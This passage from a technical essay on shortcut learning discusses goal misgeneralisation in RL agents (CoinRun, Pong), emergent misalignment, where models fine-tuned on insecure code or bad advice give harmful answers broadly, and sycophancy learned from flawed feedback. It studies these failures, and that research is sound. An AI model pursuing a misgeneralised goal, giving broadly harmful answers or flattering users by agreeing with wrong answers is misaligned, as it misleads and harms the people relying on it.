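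- *RoboFollow* (2026) found that the vision-language models underlying three policies answered only 1, 2 and 3 of 20 questions about a scene correctly. A policy built on such a model may lack the core feature altogether, whatever the shortcuts in its training data.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data and learns from a reward instead of an expert's actions. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agents earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they generally ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin. This is called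 goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carry over to the new levels but they appear to pursue the wrong goal.

The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so running right earned exactly as much reward as seeking the coin, and more exploration would not have helped distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much less frequent. Crowding out may explain why the agent learned to head for the right-hand end, since the direction of travel is the same in every frame while the coin is small and mostly off screen. But the result alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that learned one of the two goals at random would sometimes fail in the same way.

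Exploration matters when the training levels do distinguish the goals but the policy no longer tries the better action. Consider a choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and let p be the probability that the policy picks the better one. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions that earn more reward, the slope on the better action's score is

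p(1 − p).

In supervised training on the right answer, the slope is 1 − p. If p is 0.001, that slope is almost 1, while the policy gradient's is 0.001. A confidently wrong policy therefore gets almost no correction, whereas a confidently wrong classifier gets a strong one, which is why a few exceptions can preserve a core feature. The learning signal also vanishes in gradient starvation, but there it does so because the answers are already right.

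Agents that play a game well can also fail when the game changes slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse et al., 2025) tested agents and people on easier versions of Atari games. People had no trouble, but the agents' scores fell sharply. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally tracks the ball, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle. When the opponent's paddle stopped moving after each return, agents that had played almost perfectly began to miss.

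In ordinary play, the height of the opponent's paddle is strongly correlated with the ball's height, and the paddle is much larger on the screen, so crowding out could plausibly explain why Pong agents rely on the paddle instead of the ball. Training agents against an erratic opponent and testing whether they learn to watch the ball would help confirm this. A drop in score after a change to the game is generally weaker evidence, because a network may fail on any unfamiliar image even if it didn't rely on a particular shortcut.

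If levels that separate the goals are rare but not absent, training can put more weight on them, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) proposes. A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets. Suppose the coin lies away from the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that runs right gets a reward of 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.99, so a method that stops within 0.01 of the best average may accept it. Its largest regret is 1, the worst possible, so a method that minimises the largest regret would reject it.

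Approximately maximising average reward provably allows goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret provably rules it out. In simple grid worlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained with methods that select high-regret levels were more robust, although they did not always learn the ideal policy. These methods need a level generator that can produce levels where the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour. If the generator always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level, for example, an agent that simply ran right would have zero regret on every level.

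### When the broad behaviour is the smaller change

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful case for the theory because a narrow change to the model and a broad one can both fit the training data, and researchers can compare the weights each one produces.

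A linear example shows how weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, can spread harmful behaviour beyond the training topic. Suppose that fine-tuning on bad medical advice can raise the score of harmful answers through a weight g that acts on every prompt and a weight n that acts only on medical prompts. All the training prompts are medical, so the loss depends only on g + n. If g + n has to reach 2, the sum of squares is smallest at g = n = 1, where it is 2, compared with 4 for the purely narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 2. Weight decay therefore makes harmful answers more likely on every other subject too. If pretraining has made the general tendency three times as available as the narrow one, it contributes nine times as much to the score as the narrow one does, as in the two-feature example.

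In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and co-authors compared the two solutions in real models. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broad behaviour. To obtain the narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The models could learn the narrow behaviour, but the broad solution achieved a lower training loss for a given size of weight change and was less sensitive to small perturbations of the weights.

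This result supports the theory more directly than most tests of shortcuts, because it compares two solutions for the same data by the quantity that weight decay penalises. It shows that a norm penalty would favour the broad solution, but training might also reach that solution first for other reasons, such as a steeper slope at the start. The result also differs from the earlier examples of crowding out, in which the neglected feature was a valid guide to the label. Here, whether a prompt is medical carries no information about the training answers, because every prompt is medical. The data therefore cannot distinguish the two behaviours, and the preference for small weights decides between them.

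Emergent misalignment is also less general than its name suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's hidden layers. The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the correlation was close to zero. The −0.73 figure uses the best layer for each model and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the link for individual prompts is probably weaker.

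Misaligned answers also became 52.5% less common on average when Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice or conversation. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04), so researchers may not have a single broad solution whose norm they can compare with a narrow solution's. These results are still compatible with a preference for small changes, since a change that acts through existing features will affect new prompts in proportion to how strongly those prompts share the features.

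*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that response length can distort measurements of generalisation in such experiments. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from length differences between the datasets. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### When a preference for simplicity could help

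The same preference might lead a model to ignore mistakes in its feedback. If human judgements are mostly right and their errors have no pattern, the intended behaviour may be the simplest rule that fits the judgements. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) expresses this hope and cites experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023) in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. Unsupervised training on related material beforehand helped the strong model recover the right answers, perhaps because it made the intended concept easier to use.

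The compression account of Marty and colleagues suggests when this could work. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a model can predict the errors only by memorising them one by one, so it gains little from doing so. If every error instead comes from agreeing with the user, one rule predicts them all. A rule that took 50 bits to describe would save 0.47 bits per label, so after about 107 labels it would have saved more bits than it used. A preference for simplicity would then favour learning the error. Harris and colleagues make the same distinction, and give sycophancy as an example of a simple but unwanted rule that greatly reduces loss.

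One remedy is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe a better evaluator when the model is in use. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for disagreeing and s for agreeing. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test prompt described a strict evaluator, the model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions. The model learned to use the descriptions well in only six of the nine training runs.

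If s was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as disagreeing. A model without the descriptions therefore had no incentive to correct the user, so crowding out isn't needed to explain its sycophancy. The experiment shows that better information about the feedback can help, but it doesn't test whether a preference for simplicity would correct errors without that information. A test of this would keep the error rate fixed while varying how regular the errors are and how easily the model can represent the intended behaviour.
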